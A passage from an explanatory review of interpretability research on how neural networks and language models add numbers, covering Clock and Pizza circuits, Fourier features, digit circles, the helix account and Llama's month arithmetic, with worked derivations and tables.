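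This is good evidence that the first layers of Clock and Pizza networks are alike, but it doesn't show that they are the same. The method assumes that every neuron is simple when estimating phases, so it would not detect a neuron that also receives a wave in the sum. According to the paper's appendix, some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention do receive one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to attention acting as a nonlinearity too weak to convert the whole group. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", which is fair for a pure Clock but ignores a partial one.

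Their own tables also show that a gap remains. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the two numbers affect the output in the same way. On this measure, the discrepancy between constant and ordinary attention is 0.775. The table labels this a "very strong difference", but the text describes the two kinds of attention as close. Even the small gap in where neurons fire is larger than chance would produce.

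The study covers only modular addition with one modulus, in networks that use the same embedding for both numbers. It does not cover attention rates between constant and ordinary. It assumes that the numbers lie on circles, but Zhong and colleagues found clearly circular embeddings in only about a third of their one-layer transformers.

### One neuron, one rectangle

The shapes describe what enters the neurons. Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons turn a disc into scores, in networks with constant attention. A neuron with phase φ receives an amount proportional to cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ). Its weight on each candidate answer c is close to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons is roughly the same as integrating over every phase:

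∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score that peaks at the correct answer. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| multiplies all of it, as in the Pizza formula. When cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the sign inside the ReLU flips, but the integral stays the same.

A network has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles under the curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, its activation and output weight set the height, and its overall strength sets the width.

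Suppose that a network has eight neurons on the 12-hour clock with phases 45 degrees apart, and the sum is 8 + 6. Leaving aside the common factor of 0.87, only four of the neurons fire:

| Phase | Activation | Weight on answer 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 135° | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 180° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 225° | 0.26 | −0.87 | −0.22 |

The contributions add up to 0.80. Multiplying by the spacing of the phases, π/4, gives 0.62 for answer 2, close to the exact value of 0.67. The same neurons give 0.53 for answer 1 and 0.56 for answer 3, so answer 2 scores highest, even though two of the four active neurons lower its score.

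Yip and colleagues found that in the trained network they studied most closely, with 512 neurons and four main circles, the rectangles missed the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They also proved a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every sum. This limit ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 of the size of the integral. A limit below 1 means the explanation carries some information, but the proof guarantees far less accuracy than the network achieves. Of 151 trained networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and the measured error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles in those 100.

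### Voting, and false peaks at 2a and 2b

A network without any attention arrives at much the same arrangement. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, giving each network the whole addition table. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and its output phase ψ and input phase φ satisfied

2φ − ψ = 0 (mod 2π)

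This phase alignment is the doubling that Yip and colleagues found. To see what one neuron contributes, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring, which makes the algebra exact. The neuron then adds to the logit of candidate c an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's own phase, so they favour different candidates in different neurons. If the phases are spread evenly, these two terms cancel across the group, leaving the signal that the neurons share. The paper describes this as majority voting, in which each neuron's output is biased but the total is correct.

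It calls a network fully diversified if every frequency has equally many neurons of equal strength, with phases that cancel. The sum over all neurons then has a simple form. Up to a constant scale, the logit of c is

−1 + p/2 if c = a + b, + p/4 if c = 2a, + p/4 if c = 2b

with everything taken modulo p, the modulus. The false peaks at 2a and 2b come from the factor cos²(w(a−b)/2), which equals ½(1 + cos w(a−b)). When cos w(a−b) multiplies cos w(a+b−c), the result is half of cos w(2a−c) plus half of cos w(2b−c). The Pizza's weakness on nearly opposite numbers, once added up over all the frequencies, thus becomes a partial vote for doubling one of the inputs.

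For 5 + 9 modulo 23, candidate 14 scores 10.5, candidates 10 and 18 score 4.75, and the other twenty score −1. If the scale is 1, the softmax makes 14 about 300 times as probable as 10. Training enlarges the scale, so the false peaks add little to the loss.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the network with ReLU, then replaced it with other activation functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential. It fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance for 23 answers, with the plain input or its cube. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and with evenly spread phases the contributions from x cancel, so the network depends on the absolute value. Zhong and colleagues had also described the Pizza's angle-doubling using absolute values.

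The exact formula does not carry over directly to transformers. It needs all eleven frequencies that exist modulo 23, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available modulo 113. With only a few frequencies, the waves do not fully cancel, and many wrong answers get nonzero scores.

### Why training produces waves

Four facts about these networks need explaining: the numbers end up on circles, each neuron keeps one frequency, the phases align, and the neurons differ from one another.

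He and colleagues explain the first two by a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, each with its own strength and its own error in the alignment 2φ − ψ. All the frequencies grow at once, but a frequency grows faster the stronger and better aligned it already is, so the one with the best start comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. The proof assumes squared activations and small starting weights, and it covers the early part of training.

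This analysis starts by splitting the weights into waves, so it assumes that waves are the natural units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data instead, and the only circular structure it needs is the way the answers shift. If a is fixed at 3, the answer is always b shifted by 3, and each other value of a gives another shift. Early in training, these shifts control how the weights change. A shift changes a wave's phase but not its frequency, so each frequency grows independently of the others.

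Wang and colleagues also treat weight decay as setting a threshold for survival, which a neuron passes only if its starting weights let some frequency grow fast enough. They trained on 80 per cent of the sums and gave a tenth of these random answers. Without weight decay, the network memorised all its training data, including the random answers, and failed on new sums. With a decay of 0.0001, it was nearly perfect on the correct training sums, the random answers and the new sums. At 0.0005, it solved the new sums and forgot the random answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

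The waves have a counterpart in the much more general task of combining members of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members. For example, the rotations of a cube form a group, where the rule is to do one rotation after the other. Mathematicians can represent each member by a matrix so that combining members becomes multiplying matrices. The smallest building blocks of these representations are called irreducible representations. For modular addition, they are the rotations of a circle at each frequency.

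*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image), so the circles are one case of a wider rule. The theorem covers two-layer networks with squared activations trained on the complete table, and it uses an approximation to the loss that holds while the logits are small. It doesn't cover attention, so it leaves open whether a transformer uses a Clock.

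It does, however, help to connect the disc and the torus. These networks have separate input weights for the two numbers, because the order matters in most groups. In an experiment with the fifteen-member group made from addition modulo 3 and modulo 5, each neuron's two input phases were independent of each other, and its output phase was their sum:

ψ = φ₁ + φ₂

If the two input phases are equal (φ₁ = φ₂ = φ), this becomes ψ = 2φ, the condition in networks that add the embeddings. The same rule therefore covers both shapes, and the networks differ in how φ₁ relates to φ₂.

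That difference affects the false peaks. If we multiply out a squared neuron with separate phases, the terms for 2a and 2b contain the difference between φ₁ and φ₂. These terms add up across neurons if the phases are equal, because the difference is zero, but they should cancel if the phases are independent, because the difference then takes every value. He and colleagues include the false peaks in their formula for these networks, which is hard to reconcile with the independent phases they report.

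### What "the same algorithm" could mean

The best argument for one algorithm is that a short description covers every network in these studies that places numbers on circles. Each neuron takes one frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and the outputs of many varied neurons add up to a score that peaks at a + b. This description correctly predicts that bigger moduli need only a few more circles. It also fits the first layer of a network that Zhong and colleagues gave as their example of a Clock, where the disc accounts for over 99 per cent of the variance. The logits don't separate the two algorithms cleanly either, since Yip and colleagues found that a network with constant attention can match the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. On this view, "Clock" and "Pizza" name two ends of a range of phase relations, and the original metrics mostly measure where a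 network falls in that range.

However, flattening the torus into a disc destroys information. Pairs of opposite numbers on the 12-hour clock, such as 8 and 2 or 7 and 1, all land on the centre of the disc, while the torus keeps the pairs apart. Any map from the torus to the circle that passes through the disc fails on these pairs, so on a single circle the two methods compute different functions. An odd modulus reduces the problem but does not remove it, as the poor accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network on a single circle showed.

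A 99 per cent share of the variance is also less decisive than it sounds. The doubled frequencies that Yip and colleagues found are a minor part of each neuron's input, yet they make up for the Pizza's weakness on nearly opposite numbers. The waves in a + b that appear in some neurons of networks with ordinary attention could matter in the same way. This could be tested directly by removing those waves and checking whether the network starts to fail on nearly opposite pairs.

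The evidence therefore supports one strategy with more than one implementation. The shared description is enough to predict how many circles a network will learn or what a typical neuron will look like, but predicting which sums go wrong after damage also requires knowing whether the network has kept both angles or only their midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have shown that the Clock and Pizza networks are much closer than their names imply, and that the sharpest contrast is between networks that add the two embeddings and networks that keep them side by side. But their measurements still distinguish constant from ordinary attention, so they don't fully support the claim that the circuits are equivalent.

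## Do language models add numbers by rotating them on a helix?

The small networks in the last two sections learned modular addition, so it is not very surprising that they represent numbers as points on circles. Ordinary addition has no modulus, but researchers have also found circles in language models that learned about numbers from ordinary text, and some conclude that these models also add by rotation.

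### Waves in a language model's scores

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in ways such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". It then got 99.7 per cent of new sums right. (This is a different group from Zhong and colleagues, who named the Clock and the Pizza.)

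Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens layer by layer and found that between layers 20 and 30 the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Some components raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer, 108, which the paper calls approximation. Others raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number, which it calls classification. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers.

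They then treated each component's scores for the numbers from 0 to 519 as a curve and used a Fourier transform to split it into waves of different periods. A few short waves stood out, with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 repeats every five whole numbers, so it also tracks the remainder when a number is divided by 5. The MLPs also had strong long waves.

The model needs waves with both long and short periods to single out 108. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 gives 109 a score of 0.99993, compared with 1 for 108, so a tiny error could make the model choose 109. A wave of period 2 separates 108 from 109 as sharply as possible but gives 108 and 408 the same score. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final scores for this prompt peaks at 108.

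To test whether the model needs these waves, the researchers filtered them out of the attention heads, the MLPs or both. Without any filter, the model's accuracy was 99.7 per cent.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (periods above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (periods of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore do most of the approximation, while attention does much of the classification. The bottom row also shows some redundancy. Removing the MLPs' short waves does almost no harm while attention still supplies its own, but removing both sets does far more harm than the two separate removals added together.

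The waves came from the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture only on the sums, starting from random weights, no short waves stood out and accuracy stopped at 94.4 per cent. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 54 per cent when trained this way, but 100 per cent in all five runs when given frozen number embeddings from its text-trained version. Zhou and colleagues also found the short waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had not trained further and had only shown four solved examples.

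### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained probes on the residual stream of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B at the token of the number itself. The probes placed each digit on its own circle and read it off from the angle. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, they recovered every digit correctly for 91 per cent of numbers in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. Probes for the digits of the same numbers in other bases were usually less than 20 per cent accurate, and a probe that placed the whole value on a single circle was correct for less than 1 per cent of numbers. Mistral's tokens hold one digit each and Llama's hold up to three, so tokenization doesn't explain the result.

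The circle for the tens digit is closely related to a circle of period 100. The first places 375 at 7/10 of a turn and the second places it at 75/100. Half a turn on either circle changes 375 into 325.

Levy and Geva used that half turn as a causal test. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =", turned one digit's circle halfway round in layer 3, and checked whether the output changed by exactly 5 in that digit. It did in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases. In about half, the output differed from the target by less than 1 in that digit's place (less than 10 for the tens digit, for example). Editing the number along a straight line instead gave the exact target less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles clearly affect the output, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may hold other, redundant representations of the same number. In their study of arithmetic errors, Sun and colleagues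 also saw digits form clusters and then a circle in deeper layers.

### Why a spike in the spectrum is not enough

Strong waves in a model's number embeddings don't show that the model uses them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings that are not language models. The same periods stood out in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

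They prove that such a spike is necessary for a linear probe to read off a remainder, but not sufficient. A simplified version of their construction shows why. Place each number at the position

last digit + B × (the rest of the number)

With B = 0.01, 37 lands at 7.03 and 997 at 7.99, so every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 7 and 8. With B = 3, the numbers 37, 44 and 51 all land at 16, so their last digits can't be determined from their position. Yet the waves that repeat every ten numbers are equally strong in both cases, because their strength depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit.

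Fu and colleagues saw the same thing in trained networks. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer and near 0 on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Adding residual connections let the LSTM learn the remainders.

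The training text mattered too. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another, so that they no longer fitted the surrounding words, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, while preserving how often each number appeared overall, the score fell to chance, though the spikes remained after both changes.

Remainders on division by 3, 7 and 9 were near chance throughout. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' search of Llama's neurons.

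The study also suggests why Zhou and colleagues' networks learned no short waves when trained only on sums. Each number in their data was a single token, so the task involved no remainders. When nine-digit numbers are split into three-digit tokens, every output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and Fu and colleagues found that transformers trained on such sums reliably learned remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10.

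### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a straight line and tested whether models use the resulting helix. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. GPT-J and Pythia did much worse in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, but that study used numbers up to 300 and left out the short instruction that Kantamneni and Tegmark added to their prompts.

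In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, waves of period 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The direction in which the numbers from 0 to 99 varied most was close to a straight line, with larger numbers further along it. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

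The list in brackets has nine entries, and C is a matrix that assigns each entry a direction in the residual stream. One circle combined with a line traces an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. A generalized helix has several circles that share one line. The period of 100 was included partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

If a model adds by rotation, it adds the angles on each circle, as the Clock does:

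| Part of the helix | 14 | 23 | Sum | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 14 | 23 | 37 | 37 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 288° | 216° | 504° = 144° | 144° |
| Period 10 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 252° |
| Period 100 | 50.4° | 82.8° | 133.2° | 133.2° |

All four periods divide 100, so 37 and 137 are at the same point on every circle. They differ only along the line or on a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of GPT-J's important neurons promote answers in a pattern of period 200, which may help the model distinguish such numbers.

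### Fitting and testing the helix

To find C for each layer, they collected that layer's residual stream vectors for the numbers 0 to 99. They reduced each vector to 100 values with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They then used linear regression to find the C that best reproduced these values from the nine entries, and converted the result back to the full vector size.

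A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so they patched the fit into the model. Suppose the model is computing 52 + 23. They replaced the vector at "52" with the fitted helix for 14 and measured how much the logit of 37 rose. They compared this with patching in the real vector for 14 and with three other approximations:

- the first nine PCA directions, with no formula behind them
- the same circles without the line
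- a polynomial in a with nine terms

They ran the same test on five other tasks that involve a single number. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit at the layer where each method worked best.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
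| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, x = ? | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the real vector's effect, while PCA recovers 74 per cent with the same number of dimensions. This is good evidence that the formula captures what GPT-J uses to add, because PCA can use any directions and still does worse. The circles account for most of the effect, and the line adds only a little.

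The helix does worse than PCA on the last three tasks. On division by 5 it does no better than a polynomial, which has no circles. The last task is the most informative because the model only has to repeat the number a. The vectors must therefore contain some structure that the helix misses, even for numbers below 100.

Several checks support the result for addition. The helix still beat PCA when it was fitted on 80 per cent of the numbers and tested on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the success can't be due only to having nine flexible terms. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the entire vector.

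Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model might use circles rather than a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that explained 99.7 per cent of the variation along it, then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. A small error in position can turn 37 into 38, and a circle with a short period can correct it.

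### Four steps in GPT-J

At the "=" sign, the residual stream at some layers fitted the nine-entry helix for a + b better than it fitted 27 PCA directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how that helix gets there in GPT-J, whose layers they number from 0 to 27:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the last token.
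3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b, with help from a few heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The evidence for the second step is that patching in 20 of the 448 heads had 84 per cent of the effect of patching in all of them. Eleven of the 20 write the helices for a and b, which later MLPs use, and five write the helix for a + b directly to the logits. The other four do some of both.

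The evidence for the last two steps comes from separating each MLP's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. Helices for a + b fit the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly well, and these MLPs acted mostly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the MLPs affected the logits more directly.

They then looked at single neurons. With the most important 1 per cent (4,587 neurons) intact and the rest set to their averages, the model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts. For each of these neurons they modelled the input, before the nonlinear function, as a sum of lines and waves:

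input = sum, over t = a, b and a + b, of [c × t + four waves in t, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Each wave has its own height and phase, so the formula has 27 constants per neuron, which they fitted to the neuron's inputs across the sums. When they replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. If it had solved 80 per cent of the sums with the real inputs, it would solve about 60 per cent with the formula's values. The waves in a and in b dominated in the earlier layers, and the waves in a + b dominated in the later ones, as expected from the four steps.

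### What the fits leave out

The addition happens in the third step, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs do it. They suspect that the model uses the Clock's formulas, which multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, but they never isolated this multiplication.

This gap matters because Kantamneni and Tegmark count the appearance of a helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the Clock. But a Pizza network also ends up with waves in a + b, and McCracken and colleagues found that both kinds of network have neurons that take a wave in a plus a wave in b as input. So the evidence shows that GPT-J turns two helices into one, but not whether it does so by adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves cite the Pizza as a reason to expect that this step could be done in many ways.

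The helix account is also weakest for Llama3.1-8B, the model that adds best. A helix fits Llama's vectors for a and b well, but the helix for a + b explains much less of what happens at the last token than it does in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, possibly because its MLPs have a different design.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds by asking it questions that don't look like sums, such as "What month is six months after August?" They also asked about weekdays and hours, and included plain sums for comparison.

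Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama adds six months to August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Llama places the months around a circle at the token for the month, so it could instead have rotated from August to February, the way 8 + 6 ends at 2 on a clock face.

To locate the addition, they learned sets of directions for swapping values between prompts, as Juan and colleagues did for text and images. Each set had at most 16 directions. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month alone with 93 per cent success and the number of months alone with 98 per cent. Just after it, success for the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. The same change occurred at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums. A circle of months for the answer did not appear at the last token until layers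 22 to 25, too late to have produced the sum.

The researchers then copied the directions for the answer from one task to another. Inserting those from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February, since 14 is two more than 12. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40 per cent of the time. In the reverse test, inserting the directions from "six months after August" into a plain sum should make the model answer 14. More than 60 per cent of the time, the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Questions whose answer is March gave 3 or 15 depending on whether the underlying sum was 3 or 15, so the model had not yet reduced 15 to 3 at the point of copying.

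We would expect the extra hundred from circles whose periods all divide 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds when it handles months because these sums are always small.

Llama's accuracy also fits this account. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when the sum was larger. Rotation on a circle of months would treat both cases alike. When Llama got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying into a plain sum still recovered the correct total (here 30) 63 per cent of the time. Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues leave the question of how it converts 14 into February for later work.

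The results for weekdays are less tidy. With Monday numbered as 1, the sums were consistently 4 too high, so the researchers treated Monday as 5 when they copied between tasks. In another experiment, numbering the days from Saturday as 0 worked best. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and have no good explanation for them.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write mainly along the directions for the answer, and found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Keeping them and setting the rest of the layer's neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. All other layers stayed intact in both tests, so the 28 neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes to addition, but not for the whole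 calculation. Almost all the neurons that mattered for problems about months, weekdays and hours were among the 28.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's firing repeats with its period as the sum increases, and the group writes to the circle of the same period. The groups work in parallel. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the same researchers, illustrates this with 6 + 8. On the circle of period 2, both numbers are at 0, and so is the answer. On the circle of period 5, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, so the answer is at 4. On the circle of period 10, the answer, 14, is also at 4. Each neuron in a group contributes a vector along its own direction in the plane of the circle, and these vectors add up to one that points at the answer.

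The period-2 group has only two neurons. One fires when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. Setting both to zero moved probability from the right answer to the numbers one above and one below it. Zhou and colleagues attributed the same role to short waves in GPT-2-XL.

To test the circles themselves, the researchers trained probes on plain sums to find the directions for each period, then used these directions to change the sum inside the other tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and moving every circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. These changes generally moved the answer to the intended month, day or hour, even though the probes had not been trained on those tasks.

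But the effect required circles ten times their natural size. Feucht and colleagues take this to mean that the circles alone may not override the rest of the computation, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason. The experiment shows that later layers can read a sum from these circles, but not that the circles decide the answer at their normal strength. The swaps between tasks are better evidence for that because they use the model's own activations.

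Llama's neurons also suggest where the missing multiplication could happen. The neurons described so far have one key each. In Llama, each neuron has two, and its activation is the product of what they detect:

activation = g(x · k₁) × (x · k₂)

In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one key for each number. In one neuron with period 5, for example, the first key detects a starting hour that is a multiple of 5, and the second detects an offset that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. The Clock requires a product of this kind, which GPT-J's simpler neurons don't have built in.

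On plain sums, however, all 28 neurons respond to both numbers through both keys, so the division of labour is much less clear. Feucht and colleagues also don't break the products down into the terms of the Clock's formulas. They show that the neurons' combined output points to the right place on each circle, but this would be true of either a Clock or a Pizza.

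## Can the heuristic account and the helix account both be true?

One of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B fires when one number is even and the other is odd. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic for odd sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it belongs to a circle of period 2. Both descriptions fit, yet researchers often treat the two accounts as rivals. For example, *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how information moves through a model's layers during addition, lists the helix as evidence for an algorithm and the bag of heuristics as "an opposing view".

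### Nearly the same models, different sums

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and each added a closely related Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied in most detail | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Operations | all four | mainly addition |
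| GPT-J's accuracy on addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| Main test on neurons | delete them by label | replace their inputs with a formula |

Each account is strongest on the model where the other is weakest. GPT-J gets most of the sums in the heuristics study wrong, and the helix for a + b fits Llama poorly. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that the Llama neurons in the heuristics study activate in different patterns from those they found in GPT-J.

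Some of the apparent disagreement could come from the sums each study used. The helix was fitted to numbers below 100, but only about 11 per cent of the additions in the heuristics study use two numbers in that range. GPT-J's number vectors also change abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different space.

### How a wave becomes a rule

A short derivation shows how one neuron can fit both accounts. Write s for a + b, and suppose the residual stream already contains the circle of period 10 for s. A neuron multiplies the stream by its key, so what it receives from this circle is

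p · cos(2πs/10) + q · sin(2πs/10) = h · cos(2π(s − d)/10)

The numbers p and q depend on the key. Any such mixture of a cosine and a sine is a single wave with some height h, which peaks at some value d. The neuron's nonlinear function then removes the low part of the wave, which works roughly like a threshold. With a height of 1, different periods and thresholds give different rules:

| Period | Peak d | Threshold | The neuron fires when the sum |
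|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | is odd |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.58 | is between 60 and 90, or between 160 and 190 |

In the heuristics study's terms, the first two are modulo heuristics, the third is a digit pattern and the last is a range heuristic. The last label depends on which sums the researchers test. When the numbers being added are below 100, about three-quarters of the sums that activate the period-100 neuron lie between 60 and 90, so it would pass the 60 per cent test for that range. When they go up to 300, the neuron fires in six separate bands, and the largest contains only 30 per cent of the sums that activate it. No single range would match, but the rule "tens digit is 7" would, with an overlap of about 90 per cent or more. A neuron that fires in only one band of 30 numbers among sums up to 600 needs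 a longer wave or some other representation of the sum's size.

The same reasoning works one step earlier, before the network has computed the sum. Suppose a neuron receives one wave in a and one in b:

cos(2π(a − 8)/10) + cos(2π(b − 7)/10)

This equals 2 when a ends in 8 and b ends in 7, and at most 1.81 otherwise. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron fires only for that pair of endings, so it is a lookup feature like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 6 and 9.

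### How rules add up to a wave

The derivation also runs in the other direction. Take ten neurons whose waves of period 10 peak at the ten possible last digits, and set every threshold to 0. Let each neuron raise the score of a candidate answer c by cos(2π(c − d)/10) times its activation. For 48 + 27, five of them fire:

| Neuron peaks at sums ending in | Activation | Adds to answers ending in 5 | Adds to answers ending in 4 |
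|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | | 2.50 | 2.02 |

For every sum a + b and every candidate answer c, the neurons' ten contributions add up to exactly 2.5 · cos(2π(a + b − c)/10). A set of last-digit rules and a wave of period 10 can therefore describe the same computation, since the rules describe the individual neurons and the wave describes their total.

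The matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues would label the third neuron "sum ends in 5" with a perfect score, because it looks only at the sums that activate the neuron most, and those are exactly the ones ending in 5. Yet the neuron also fires at 81 per cent of full strength for sums ending in 4 or 6. A high matching score therefore doesn't show whether a neuron follows a sharp rule or responds as a smooth wave with its peak at the matched sums.

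This may also partly explain why removing one type of heuristic left about two-thirds of the matching sums correct. If we delete the neuron that peaks at 5, answers ending in 5 still score higher than those ending in 4 (1.50 versus 1.21), because the neighbouring neurons overlap.

A neuron can also follow a sharp rule. If it reads the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 with equal weight, its input is 3 when the sum has the right last digit and at most 0.5 otherwise, so any threshold between those values gives an exact last-digit rule. The helix therefore allows both sharp and graded neurons, and only measured activations can show which ones a model has.

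### Which mistakes the waves predict

Consider a simplified model that scores each candidate c for 48 + 27 by adding one wave for each period of the helix, all of equal height:

score(c) = sum over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of cos(2π(75 − c)/T)

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 65 or 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
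| 55 or 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 73 or 77 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 74 or 76 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

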